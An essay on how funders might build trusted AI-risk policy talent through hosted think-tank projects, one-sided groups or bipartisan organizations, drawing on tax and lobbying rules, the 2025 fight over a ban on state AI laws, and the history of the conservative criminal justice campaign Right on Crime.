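# Hosted projects, one-sided groups and bipartisan organizations: how to build trusted AI risk policy talent on the right and the left

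## The choice and the forms an organization can take

A funder who wants Republicans or Democrats in Washington to take severe AI risks seriously has to decide where the people who understand those risks should work. The funder could pay for a position at a think tank that one party already trusts, start a new group that speaks openly as conservative or progressive, or start an organization led by a Republican and a Democrat. Someone who knows the subject and wants to be useful faces the same decision when choosing a job, and has to judge which employer would keep a skeptical congressional aide listening.

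AI risk policy is government policy on severe harms from advanced AI. The usual list includes loss of control (AI systems acting in ways their operators cannot correct), mass-casualty misuse such as help with a biological weapon, and attacks on critical systems like power grids. AI policy as a whole also covers chatbots for children, copyright, jobs and data centers. Many politicians come to the subject through those other issues and have never thought about loss of control.

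"Talent" covers analysts, who write papers and testimony; congressional staff, who draft bills and brief members; political appointees, who run agencies and usually leave when the president does; and advocates, who lobby and organize. Placement means getting a trained person into a job in Congress, an agency, the White House or a think tank. Some of these people may become trusted messengers, whose standing in a group leads its members to take unfamiliar claims seriously. If that effect is weak, the choice of organization matters much less, and a funder could hire the best analysts and place them anywhere.

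An organization that starts well can still be captured or marginalized later. A captured organization serves the interests of its host, party, allies or funders instead of its original purpose. A marginalized organization may keep itself or its message intact, but the people it wants to reach ignore it. Guarding against one risk can increase the other, because refusing every compromise with a party makes a group harder to capture but also easier to ignore.

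### Four forms

An ideological institution is an established think tank, union or advocacy group that people in politics know to be on the right, like the Heritage Foundation, or on the left, like the Center for American Progress. It becomes a project's host when it legally houses the project, employs its staff and lends it a name. A hosted project has its own brand or staff inside the host. For example, Right on Crime, the conservative campaign for criminal justice reform, is a project of the Texas Public Policy Foundation. A spin-out starts inside a host and later becomes independent.

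The other forms are independent from the start. A one-sided organization openly belongs to one political camp and speaks to that camp. A recent example is the Alliance for a Better Future, a group of social conservatives working on AI. A bipartisan organization openly identifies with both parties, tries to balance them, and puts people from each in its leadership. Public First Action, for example, has a former Republican congressman and a former Democratic one in its leadership. A nonpartisan organization differs from a bipartisan one in that it claims no party identity.

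By default, the powers that matter day to day fall as follows, though a contract can move most of them.

| Form | Example | Who employs the staff | Who signs off on publications | Who owns the name | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted project | Right on Crime | The host | The host's management | The host | The host's board |
| Spin-out | R Street Institute, which left the Heartland Institute in 2012 | The new group, once staff move over | The new group's management | The new group, if it picks a new name or the old host hands over the old one | The new group's board |
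| One-sided organization | Alliance for a Better Future | The group itself | Its own management | The group | Its own board |
| Bipartisan organization | Public First Action | The group itself | Its own leaders, from both parties | The group | Its own board |

The last two rows are legally identical. An organization is bipartisan because of who leads it, and no tax rule requires that balance to last, so it depends on bylaws or habit. A new group can also borrow people from an ideological institution without becoming its project. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Brad Littlejohn describes helping to create the Alliance while keeping his day job at American Compass, a conservative think tank that supported the work. A funder who supplies most of the budget can close an organization of any of the four forms by withdrawing, regardless of its bylaws.

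### Charities and lobbying groups

Most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. According to an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chart of tax-exempt organizations, donors to these charities can deduct their gifts, but the charities may do only limited lobbying and may not campaign for or against candidates. The campaign ban is absolute. Under the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, it covers public statements for or against a candidate made on the organization's behalf, as well as voter education that favors one side's candidate. A charity can legally be openly conservative or progressive, and it can argue about what conservatives should think of AI, as long as it does not support or oppose candidates.

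The IRS defines lobbying more narrowly than most people expect. It covers contacting legislators or their staff, or urging the public to contact them, to propose, support or oppose legislation. Educational work on a policy question does not count. An analyst at a charity can therefore brief a Senate aide on how an AI model might help someone make a pathogen, and the briefing becomes lobbying only when the analyst pushes for or against a bill. Legislation excludes the actions of executive agencies, so arguing with the Commerce Department about one of its rules is not lobbying either. It does include the confirmation of appointees, which matters for placement. Under this definition, a charity is lobbying if it urges senators to confirm a nominee who understands AI, but not if it suggests the name to the White House beforehand.

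How much is too much? The default test is whether lobbying makes up a "substantial part" of the charity's activities, which is vague. Charities other than churches and private foundations can choose a dollar limit instead. Under the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the limit starts at 20 percent of spending for a charity with a budget of up to $500,000, and the rate on each further slice falls until the total reaches $1 million. Some cases:

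- A charity that spends $500,000 a year may put $100,000 into lobbying.
- At $2 million a year the limit is $250,000.
- At $17 million it is $1 million, and it stays there however large the charity grows.

A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit in a given year pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it overspends heavily across four years. The limit applies to the legal entity, so a hosted AI project has to share one allowance with its host's programs on taxes, energy and schools. A small independent charity has its own allowance and may spend a larger share of its budget on lobbying than a large host may. This is an advantage of independence for a group that expects to fight over bills.

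A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, can make lobbying its main activity, but gifts to it generally are not deductible, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. It can also do some election work, as long as that is not its main activity. The IRS bars a group that lost its 501(c)(3) status through heavy lobbying from becoming a 501(c)(4) afterwards, so the order in which founders set things up matters. Institutions that want both deductible gifts and the freedom to lobby Congress heavily often run two entities, as Heritage does with its separate advocacy arm.

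### Fiscal sponsorship

A project that isn't a separate legal entity can raise tax-deductible donations through fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity houses or funds it for a fee. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), a guide for small nonprofits, describes two common models.

Under comprehensive sponsorship, or Model A, the project becomes a program of the charity. The two sides first sign an agreement on duties, fees and exit. Donors then give to the charity, which typically keeps 10 to 15 percent and handles payroll, accounting and tax filings. The project's employees and assets become the charity's, which exposes the assets to the charity's financial troubles. The charity has final authority over operations, so its board can change the project's direction.

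Model C is a looser arrangement in which the charity accepts the gifts, passes them on as grants and keeps perhaps 4 to 9 percent, while the project remains a separate body that runs its own affairs. On $1 million of gifts, Model A therefore costs $100,000 to $150,000 and Model C $40,000 to $90,000. The extra money under Model A pays for administration, but the project gives up autonomy.

Even the looser model leaves the charity some control, because its own tax exemption is at stake. Under the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), a charity may fund groups that are not tax-exempt only if it keeps "control and discretion" over the use of the money for charitable purposes. The ruling covers spending and does not require a sponsor to edit a project's papers. Under Model A, the sponsor has an editorial veto because it is the employer. A think tank that starts a program itself is in the same position,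 often without an agreement, since there is no second party to sign one.

TSNE's *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2023), a white paper from a nonprofit that sponsors projects, recommends that the sponsorship agreement promise to transfer all of a project's assets and liabilities if it becomes independent. These can include intellectual property, leases and other contracts, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship*, and some contracts forbid transfer without the other party's consent. A project should settle who keeps its name before the name becomes its main asset, while its bargaining position is probably strongest.

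### Super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that spends money on elections. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the campaign finance laws. According to its *Registering as a Super PAC*, a super PAC may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other political committees, but it may not give to federal candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. It must register within ten days of raising or spending more than $1,000.

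Super PACs date from 2010. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed companies to spend without limit on elections, and in *SpeechNow* an appeals court lifted the limits on what individuals could give to committees that only spend independently. The FEC's *AO 2010-11* (2010), an advisory opinion, applied both rulings and let such committees take unlimited gifts from companies and unions as well. Super PACs report their donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money can stay hidden. This secrecy is awkward for any group that relies on being trusted.

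A super PAC can reward a member of Congress who votes for an AI safety bill, or pressure one who might vote against it, but it is poorly suited to employing analysts. Groups that want to do research, lobbying and election spending usually need several related entities, which gives opponents more than one set of donors to ask about.

### The vote on state AI laws

This was a fairly specialized concern until the summer of 2025, when Congress came close to barring states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The idea came from the right. According to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Adam Thierer of R Street first proposed it in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, took it up in May 2025, and the House passed it as part of President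 Trump's budget bill. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China.

Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, a budget bill of this kind may contain only provisions that affect the budget, so Cruz then tied the ban to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), this backfired when opponents warned that states could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program, far more than the $500 million set aside for AI.

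Those opponents had little else in common. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes opposition from the House Freedom Caucus, Heritage's advocacy arm and over 140 civil society groups organized by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy nonprofit. Unions and faith groups joined them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Democratic side, counted 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors against the ban. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's show to denounce "AI amnesty" and, by his own account, texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral. This was a transpartisan coalition, an alliance whose members keep their own ideologies and back one policy for different reasons.

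Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the pivotal senator. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions for child safety and for her state's law against AI imitations of musicians, then backed out and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The amendment passed 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

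The margin exaggerates the agreement. Cruz himself voted to strike the ban after his deal collapsed, and *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports the head of one children's advocacy group saying that, only hours earlier, the ban had looked as if it might survive. The arguments that moved Republicans were mostly about children, artists, states' rights and distrust of large technology companies. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene came closest to raising AI risk when she wrote that nobody knows what AI will be capable of in ten years. The episode is therefore good evidence that conservatives will fight the AI industry when other conservatives ask them to, but much weaker evidence that they accept the argument about losing control of AI.

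It also showed how few people on the right worked on AI. Littlejohn, who belonged to a Signal chat of conservatives that helped defeat the ban, calls conservative AI policy "a virtually non-existent domain until quite recently" and estimates that it now has room for a couple of dozen people. He was announcing a new organization, but his estimate does not flatter his side. He and his allies decided that a group chat would not be enough for the next round, so they built the Alliance.

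The privacy group EPIC has contested a series of federal preemption moves since December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A June draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would preempt state laws for three years, and a safety group criticized it for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Democratic gains in the November midterms have changed the audience again. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

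## The case for building inside ideological institutions

An AI specialist who joins a well-known conservative think tank can usually get a meeting that the same person could not get alone. The congressional aide already knows the institution, has probably used its research, and doesn't have to wonder about the visitor's motives. The institution also has donors who trust its judgment, sister organizations in other states, and a settled way of talking about government that its allies recognize. A new group would need years to earn all of this, and Congress is drafting AI bills now. A union or a progressive think tank could do the same for a project aimed at Democrats, though the longest record of this approach comes from the right.

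Supporters of hosting believe that standing matters more than expertise at the start. Loss of control is a strange idea to most politicians, and conservatives have some reason to suspect that whoever raises it wants a larger federal government. That suspicion is hard to maintain when the warning comes from an institution that has opposed larger government for decades. If this is right, one good hire at the right institution may achieve more than a new organization with a staff of ten. Right on Crime is the best evidence for this, because it grew out of one job.

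### One analyst in Austin

The Texas Public Policy Foundation had been the state's free-market think tank since 1989 but had no crime analyst until 2005. According to *The Conservative War on Prisons* (Dagan and Teles 2012), Tim Dunn, an oilman and Republican donor, paid for the position, and Marc Levin took it. Dunn had come to doubt the criminal justice system through Charles Colson, a Nixon aide who went to prison over Watergate, left as an evangelical Christian and founded the ministry Prison Fellowship.

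Levin's timing was good. Tom Craddick, the first Republican speaker of the Texas House in more than a century, had just given the corrections committee to Jerry Madden, a conservative who knew little about prisons. Madden remembers Craddick's instructions as "Don't build new prisons. They cost too much." Madden and his Senate counterpart, the Democrat John Whitmire, concluded that too many people were failing probation and going to prison. They first proposed releasing reliable people from probation early so that officers could concentrate on the rest. The legislature passed the bill in 2005, but Governor Rick Perry vetoed it after prosecutors objected.

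By 2007 legislative analysts were forecasting a shortage of 17,700 prison beds within five years, and the prison agency wanted three new prisons. Madden and Whitmire offered a revised probation bill instead, with money for addiction treatment, halfway houses and short lockups for people who broke probation rules. This time Perry agreed. Right on Crime puts the package's cost at $241 million, compared with a projected $2 billion for prisons.

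The prison population stopped growing, and in 2011 Texas closed a prison for the first time in decades. Levin (2015) told a House committee that since the change, the state's incarceration rate had fallen by more than 12 percent and its crime rate by more than 24 percent, and that taxpayers had avoided over $2 billion in prison costs. Right on Crime now claims that Texas has closed 11 prisons and saved $4 billion. The savings are hard to check because they depend on how many prisons Texas would otherwise have built, and crime was falling nationwide anyway. Legislators elsewhere still found the numbers useful because Texas has a reputation for being tough on crime.

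The host mattered most when Levin took the story to other states. The Texas foundation belongs to the State Policy Network, which links free-market think tanks in every state. In 2012 Levin was the only full-time crime analyst at any of them, so colleagues at the other think tanks called him with questions about prisons. He spoke at their conferences, co-wrote their articles and briefs, and traveled to meet their legislators. An independent group would have had to find those people state by state.

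He turned this work into a national campaign in December 2010. An attendee from the ACLU pointed out that Republicans had just won new majorities in 19 state legislatures, bringing in hundreds of new lawmakers who had promised to cut spending. The campaign's centerpiece was a Statement of Principles, a short list of conservative reasons to judge prisons by their results and costs, like any other government program. Newt Gingrich signed it, as did former attorney general Edwin Meese, former drug czar William Bennett, the anti-tax activist Grover Norquist and Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group. So did the heads of many state think tanks. Even Perry, who had vetoed the 2005 bill, eventually signed, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Former Texas Governor Rick Perry Joins Right on Crime Campaign*.

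South Carolina passed a reform package in 2010, North Carolina and Louisiana in 2011, Georgia in 2012 and 2013, and Mississippi in 2014. Republicans controlled both legislative chambers in all five states. In 2018 President Trump signed the First Step Act, which reduced some federal sentences and expanded programs meant to prevent reoffending. *Criminal Justice*, a page from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, which hosts Right on Crime, credits the campaign with carrying the Texas ideas into 16 other states. Right on Crime says it has advocated reforms in 38. Advocating in a state is easier than changing its laws, and a funder can't tell from either figure how many of those laws would have failed without the campaign.

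### Why conservatives listened

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that studies do not move committed partisans until someone they regard as one of their own reassures them that the new information does not threaten their identity. Dagan and Teles call this "identity vouching" and use it to explain the change on prisons. They argue that only people with unquestioned conservative records, working in organizations that conservatives saw as central to the movement, could have done the vouching. Researchers have tested parts of this idea in experiments with messengers. The prison case shows how it worked among a few dozen people, many of whom had known each other for decades.

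The insiders who vouched for reform began by changing how conservatives saw prisons. Fiscal conservatives came to see them as another expensive government service run by people with no incentive to improve it, much like public schools. Evangelicals came to see prisoners as people whom God could redeem. Levin did this carefully in his 2015 testimony. He told the committee that conservatives had been right to react against the permissiveness of the 1960s, but that the reaction had swept too many nonviolent people into prison. He also presented the growth of federal criminal law as an intrusion on the states, so a Republican could agree with all of this without conceding anything to liberals.

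The recruiting depended on friendships. Pat Nolan, a former Republican leader in the California Assembly, had helped pass harsh sentencing laws before an FBI corruption sting sent him to prison. Afterwards he ran Prison Fellowship's policy arm. He called old allies from Young Americans for Freedom, a conservative youth group, and by the mid-2000s they were meeting regularly to plan. They started with causes evangelicals would easily support, such as prisoners' religious freedom and an end to prison rape, and only later took up sentencing. Norquist, who had urged Republicans in 1993 to campaign on crime, told Dagan and Teles (*How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, 2015) that he changed his mind because the ideas came from people he respected, such as David Keene, then a leader of the American Conservative Union.

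A Republican governor who wanted to send fewer people to prison could point to the signatures of Meese and Bennett, who were hard to accuse of sympathy for criminals. Nolan said the aim was "total legitimacy" among conservatives. It seems to have worked for a while, since none of Gingrich's rivals attacked him over prisons in the 2012 presidential primary. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of conservative state legislators that had promoted mandatory minimum sentences in the 1990s, began to circulate bills that would reduce prison populations. In the R Street Institute's *As prisons squeeze budgets, GOP rethinks crime focus*, Eli Lehrer, a signatory, called the push for new sentencing rules the right's most important social reform effort since the pro-life movement.

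This is good evidence that standing matters, but weaker evidence that it has to come from a think tank. Levin borrowed his from the Texas foundation, but Colson and Nolan brought their own and worked from a prison ministry that no think tank owned. The choice of institution also matters, because a right-leaning host can still lack standing with mainstream conservatives. The libertarian Cato Institute attacked the drug war for years while they treated it as eccentric. Julie Stewart left Cato to found an independent group, Families Against Mandatory Minimums, in 1992, and she got Congress to moderate federal drug sentences only slightly. But politicians were competing to look tough on crime for years while her group worked, so it is a poor test of independence.

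Dagan and Teles also found that none of the major conservative reformers, who did the persuading, was an expert in sentencing policy, which is relevant to anyone recruiting AI specialists. The reformers learned enough to argue well and got the technical work from other people.

### How much credit the host deserves

Those other people are one of several rival explanations for what happened. Another is that crime had been falling since the early 1990s. By the early 2000s few voters still named it as the country's most important problem, and after the September 11 attacks terrorism took its place. Democrats had also passed tough crime laws of their own, which left Republicans with less to gain from the issue. A think tank can prepare for changes like these but can't create them, and Dagan and Teles think reform would have been impossible without them. Levin, who now works at the Council on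 Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan think tank, similarly writes in Washington Monthly's *Criminal Justice Reform Isn't Dead* (2026) that reform is more likely when crime is falling.

Budget pressure explains less than one might expect, at least in Texas, which was forecasting a large surplus in 2007, with the recession still a year away. Cost still mattered because Republicans had taken full control of the state government in 2003 and would be responsible for the cost of any new prison. Texas law also makes it awkward to overfill existing prisons, because the attorney general and the governor must certify any increase once the system nears capacity. Shortage of money may explain more of what happened after 2008, when other states copied Texas.

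The most serious rival explanation is that the states had outside help. The Council of State Governments, a bipartisan body that serves state officials, did the analysis behind the 2007 Texas package. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a large centrist foundation, then led an effort that sent experts to one state after another to study its prison data and propose ways to reduce the number of prisoners, at little or no cost to the state. ALEC's new model bills drew on Pew's recommendations. Pew also helped pay for Levin's and Nolan's advocacy, and for Madden's speaking tours in the same states where its experts were working. This overlap makes it very hard to separate the effect of conservative messengers from the effect of free, competent staff work.

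Still, Pew's behavior is some evidence. Its staff had hired a conservative pollster to test messages, and they chose to spend money on conservative messengers rather than more analysts. The openly liberal Public Welfare Foundation also funded both the Texas foundation and Nolan's group. Seema Gajwani, who ran its criminal justice program, said of the conservatives, "They use different words, which is what we want them to do." It mattered that Dunn's money had created Levin's job before the outsiders arrived. The outsiders neither hid their grants nor advertised them, so conservatives could take the credit and the cause looked like their own.

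The strongest evidence against the claim that a host was necessary comes from the years before Levin. Around 2000, activists at the ACLU of Texas began working with Republican legislators and argued for limits on police partly by quoting the Bible on false witness. One of them, Scott Henson, built a relationship with Representative Ray Allen, who chaired the corrections committee before Madden. In 2003 Allen won a compromise version of a bill to reduce penalties for drug possession. So liberals with no conservative employer had already found a Republican sponsor and learned to argue in conservative terms.

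Levin seems to have been one of several contributors to the 2007 law and a much more important figure in its spread. The evidence is mostly interviews with participants, who remember their own part best, and nobody has compared similar states with and without the campaign.

Dagan and Teles doubt that many causes can repeat it. In their 2015 journal article, *The Social Construction of Policy Feedback*, they argue that prison guards, police and prosecutors were organized but lacked the place inside the Republican Party that gun owners, Christian conservatives and small businesses have. When a core member of a party's coalition feels threatened, the others come to its aid. For example, when environmentalists tried to win over evangelicals with the idea of "creation care", leading evangelicals rejected it because it would have split them from the energy companies that Republicans depend on.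 Dagan and Teles also expected the method to suit causes that shrink government, such as limits on surveillance, and to fail for causes that need more regulation.

Both conditions are awkward for AI risk policy, which usually involves mandatory testing, incident reports or a government power to stop a dangerous model. Conservatives can describe these as national security measures, and that may well be enough. It is less clear whether AI companies have become core members of the Republican coalition. The 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws suggests they had not by July 2025, but the deal Senator Cruz nearly closed suggests they nearly had.

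Conservative framing also changed the policy itself. The idea of moving money out of prisons came from George Soros's Open Society Institute, which in 2003 wanted to spend the money on schools, clinics and parks in the neighborhoods that sent the most people to prison. By the time Pew was promoting the idea to Republican states, most of the money went to probation, treatment and other parts of the justice system. Leaders of the ACLU and the Sentencing Project, a reform group, complained about this and about how small the prison cuts were. Others objected that the conservative case included little about race. A conservative host could similarly turn a warning about losing control of AI into a plan to beat China.

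### What happened when crime rose

Alaska passed its version, Senate Bill 91, in 2016. The state had expected to have 27 percent more prisoners by 2024. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Applauds Alaska Leaders for Comprehensive Public Safety Reform* (2016) reported a forecast that the law would instead shrink the prison population by 13 percent and save $380 million, of which $98 million would go into treatment, supervision and services for victims. Right on Crime's *Alaska's Senate Bill 91 Draws on a Decade of Conservative Criminal Justice* presented the bill as part of a conservative tradition. Levin had told Congress a year earlier that the campaign did not endorse legislation, but ALEC listed Right on Crime among the bill's supporters.

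Crime went up, and Alaskans blamed the law. Right on Crime replied that violent crime in the state had been rising for three decades, and that major parts of the law would not take effect until January 2018. On timing alone that was a strong answer, but it did not help much. The Appeal's *Alaska Passed Sweeping Criminal Justice Reforms. Its New Governor Just Unraveled Them* (2019) describes an ad on the Alaska Republican Party's Facebook page during the 2018 race for governor, which praised Mike Dunleavy for voting against the "catch and release" bill. Dunleavy won. The state Senate approved the rollback unanimously, according to the Juneau Empire's *The Alaska Senate just passed a crime bill* (2019), and he signed it in July 2019, three years after the original law. The new law repealed and replaced much of the old one and toughened sentences for many felonies.

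Louisiana's reforms lasted longer but ended in much the same way. The state passed a large package in 2017, and in February 2024 its legislative auditor reported that the prison population had fallen and the state had saved $152.7 million. Right on Crime asked lawmakers to read the audit before acting. Instead, according to Reason's *Red States Are Reversing Criminal Justice Reform* (2024), they went ahead in a special session called by the new Republican governor, Jeff Landry, abolishing parole for future offenders and cutting the credits that inmates earn toward early release. Kentucky toughened its sentences the same year.

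The signatures and the conservative vocabulary had made it safe for Republicans to vote for reform, but did much less to make repeal politically risky. A host's reputation persuades its own side that a policy is respectable, but voters frightened by rising crime aren't concerned with respectability. AI safety rules could come under similar pressure if, for example, an American company lost ground to a Chinese one and blamed the rules.

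The setbacks are not the whole record. Just Security's *Criminal Justice Reform Didn't End — It Decentralized* reports a Princeton count of at least 654 state reform laws between 2021 and 2025, including 96 in 2024 and 115 in 2025. Republican-leaning states enacted more of them than Democratic-leaning ones. Most were modest, though, and a count gives a small change in court fees the same weight as a sentencing overhaul. In Washington, Senate Republicans have put the subject on the back burner, according to NOTUS's *What Happened to Trump's Big Push for Criminal Justice Reform?*

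### Right on Crime in 2026

Right on Crime still belongs to the Texas foundation and has grown from Levin alone to 14 analysts, researchers and lawyers. Its executive director is Brett Tolman, a former federal prosecutor. Much of its work is similar to what it did in 2015. In the spring of 2026 it promoted jobs for people with criminal records, state IDs for released prisoners, and a Georgia law that makes it easier for them to get occupational licenses.

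Its agenda for the Texas legislature that meets in January 2027 has three items, which Right on Crime describes as follows:

- Prosecutors would have to show grand juries the evidence that favors the accused.
- The state's insurance department would take over the regulation of bail bondsmen.
- Texas would get a system for dealing with prosecutors who "fail to uphold their oath".

The grand jury rule protects defendants. The item on prosecutors has the opposite aim, and the Texas Public Policy Foundation describes the problem more bluntly as "Rogue Prosecutors" who don't pursue serious crimes. Governor Greg Abbott is campaigning on the same theme, according to Fox News' *Abbott turns up heat on Talarico, Soros-backed DAs over Texas crime*. The campaign became famous for shortening sentences and reducing the number of people in prison, but none of the three items would directly do either. Fear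 of crime doesn't explain the shift very well, because only 1 percent of Texas voters named crime as the state's top issue in an August poll cited in TDCAA's *Interim Update* (2026), a newsletter for the state's prosecutors.

*Trump is making it harder for dangerous people to get bail* (Pressley and Tolman, 2025) supported the president's order against cashless bail and also argued that judges should release low-risk defendants without payment. That position is defensible, and reformers inside a conservative institution probably have to take many like it. A May 2026 press release is harder to connect to the mission. In it, Right on Crime endorsed another think tank's paper on why the White House needs a secure events facility, and Tolman called the building a "commonsense step" for public safety.

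It is unclear whether the host changed the campaign or the campaign moved with the conservative movement as a whole. Right on Crime needs Republicans to keep listening to it, so it might have ended up in the same place even as a purely independent conservative group. Some on the right would like it to move further. Blaze Media's *Trump's crime plan can't repeat his first-term mistake* urged the president to abandon criminal justice reform altogether.

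### AI programs inside conservative think tanks

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank in Washington, has the AI program whose work comes closest to severe risk. Its headcount nearly tripled in 2025, according to its *Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2025). It has an AI policy team and a fellowship for conservative policy staff, and in March 2026 it launched a sister 501(c)(4) (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026).

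The Foundation for American Innovation's most direct work on severe harm concerns biological weapons. In the spring of 2026 its president, Zach Graves, and two senior fellows, Dean Ball and Josh Wentzel, led an open letter, signed by the heads of major AI labs, asking Congress to require companies that make DNA and RNA to order to screen those orders and keep records. The concern was that AI may give untrained people the knowledge they have so far lacked to make such weapons. Ball also argued that the government should test frontier models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities before release, through voluntary agreements with the labs. The foundation reports that the Commerce Department's testing center now has such agreements with all five leading American labs. This is the foundation's own account of its influence, and many others also wanted them. The foundation gives less attention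 to loss of control. Its closest work is a proposal by three fellows for overseeing AI agents while they run, with ways to intervene and report incidents.

The same think tank opposes much of what AI safety groups ask for. Ball argued against any mandatory licensing of models. In 2026 the think tank launched Frontier Legal Defense, a project to protect AI and other new technologies from "government overreach and novel legal threats". It also counted the Justice Department's move to block Colorado's AI law as progress. It has close ties to the industry. Several frontier labs helped sponsor its 2025 gala, and Ball has since joined OpenAI while remaining a non-resident senior fellow at the think tank.

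This record fits Dagan and Teles's prediction fairly well. The think tank supports government action on AI risk where a conservative can call it national security, but it prefers voluntary agreements for the labs. The mandate in the open letter would apply to companies that make genetic material, not to the companies whose chief executives signed it. A safety advocate could still call this a success, because mandatory DNA screening would reduce a severe risk and a conservative institution asked for it in its own name.

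The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, is spending more and aiming elsewhere. In November 2025 the America First Policy Institute (2025) announced "Winning the AI Race", a three-year, $10 million initiative that it called the conservative movement's most significant investment in the subject. Its four aims are:

- faster innovation, with well-paid manufacturing jobs;
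- "human dignity", which covers political bias, children and workers;
- protection from foreign adversaries;
- more efficient government.

Foreign adversaries could include someone who uses AI to build a weapon, so an analyst there could work on misuse. None of the four aims mentions AI systems that their own developers cannot control.

The Heritage Foundation's technology policy work has centered on the power of large companies and on children and families. Its advocacy arm opposed the ban on state AI laws in 2025, which it could do without taking a position on loss of control. The Texas Public Policy Foundation has approached AI partly through policing. In September 2025, its criminal justice project, Right on Crime, released a study of AI in law enforcement, a natural subject for the project but one only distantly related to catastrophic risk.

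American Compass works mainly on wages, trade and domestic industry, and it took up AI because of the technology's effects on people and their work. In early 2026, it and the Foundation for American Innovation hosted a discussion on "Preserving Human Competence in an Age of AI", with speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. American Compass also employed Littlejohn while he helped build the Alliance for a Better Future.

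## The case for new organizations on one side

Analysts at the Foundation for American Innovation or the America First Policy Institute can argue with their employer's existing positions, but they can't ignore them. People who would rather found a new group find this too constraining. They want an openly conservative or progressive organization that works only on AI.

The best argument for new single-issue groups is that AI doesn't have to compete with other priorities inside them. The president of a broader think tank can ask a committee chair for only so many favors in a year, and taxes or immigration will usually come before AI. A single-issue group can also reject a deal that a larger institution would accept to advance another goal. Donors can judge it more easily because it works on only one subject.

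A new group also avoids a host's approval process and funders. Senators Cruz and Blackburn's 2025 deal on state AI laws collapsed within days, and an analyst who needed several colleagues to clear a statement could easily have missed the chance to comment. AI labs helped pay for the Foundation for American Innovation's gala. Whatever effect that had on its papers, a new group can refuse such money from the start. On the left, a new group would not have to clear its views on AI and jobs with a host's union donors.

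The case for a new one-sided group is strongest when the group has to oppose its own party's president. Mitchell (2026), in *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*, reported that the White House had tried at least twice to kill state bills on AI and child safety, in Utah and Florida. On March 20, 2026, it released a framework for federal AI legislation that many child safety advocates thought too weak. The America First Policy Institute had described its AI agenda as "in alignment with" the administration's work, so its analysts were badly placed to lead the objections. Three days after the framework came out, a new conservative group, the Alliance for a Better Future, launched and asked for more.

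### From a Signal group to a launch

The Alliance grew out of the Signal group of conservatives who had fought the ban on state AI laws. According to Littlejohn, its members stayed in touch after the Senate vote and gradually added allies. In early September 2025 they met under a working name, the Conservative AI Policy Coalition, to plan for the next attempt at a ban.

They came away with two aims. The first was a shared statement of principles that conservative technology experts and pro-family advocates would sign, built around the slogan "no preemption without protection". They argued that Congress should not override state AI laws until it had passed its own protections for families, workers and communities. The second was to get more state laws passed in the meantime, such as age limits on AI companions, the chatbots that act as friends or partners.

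This was close to Right on Crime's Statement of Principles, and the group could have stopped there. Signing a statement takes little effort, and the signers can go back to their own jobs. But Littlejohn writes that the plan soon needed something "more institutionally robust than a Signal group". He doesn't list the reasons, though the plan suggests some. A chat group has no bank account, so it can't hire lobbyists or buy ads. It also has no staff to follow a bill through a state legislature once the emergency has passed. The other side had money and staff. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had backed Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC that opposes strict AI rules and was running ads in Texas and New York, which had both passed AI laws.

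So Littlejohn and his allies went to Tim Estes, an AI entrepreneur who was prominent in the campaign for children's online safety. Together they designed an organization that would draw on the staff and influence of existing social-conservative institutions. After several months of quiet preparation, they launched it on March 23, 2026. Estes became chairman, and the chief executive was Janet Kelly, who had been Virginia's secretary of health and human resources under Republican Governor Glenn Youngkin. Littlejohn returned to his job at American Compass but continued to chair the policy council, which develops the agenda.

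Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) lists council representatives from nine organizations, including the Family Policy Alliance, the Institute for Family Studies, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the American Principles Project, all four well known among social conservatives. The Alliance planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026. According to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*, the money would go toward lobbying in Washington and the states, and toward advertising featuring parents, creators and workers.

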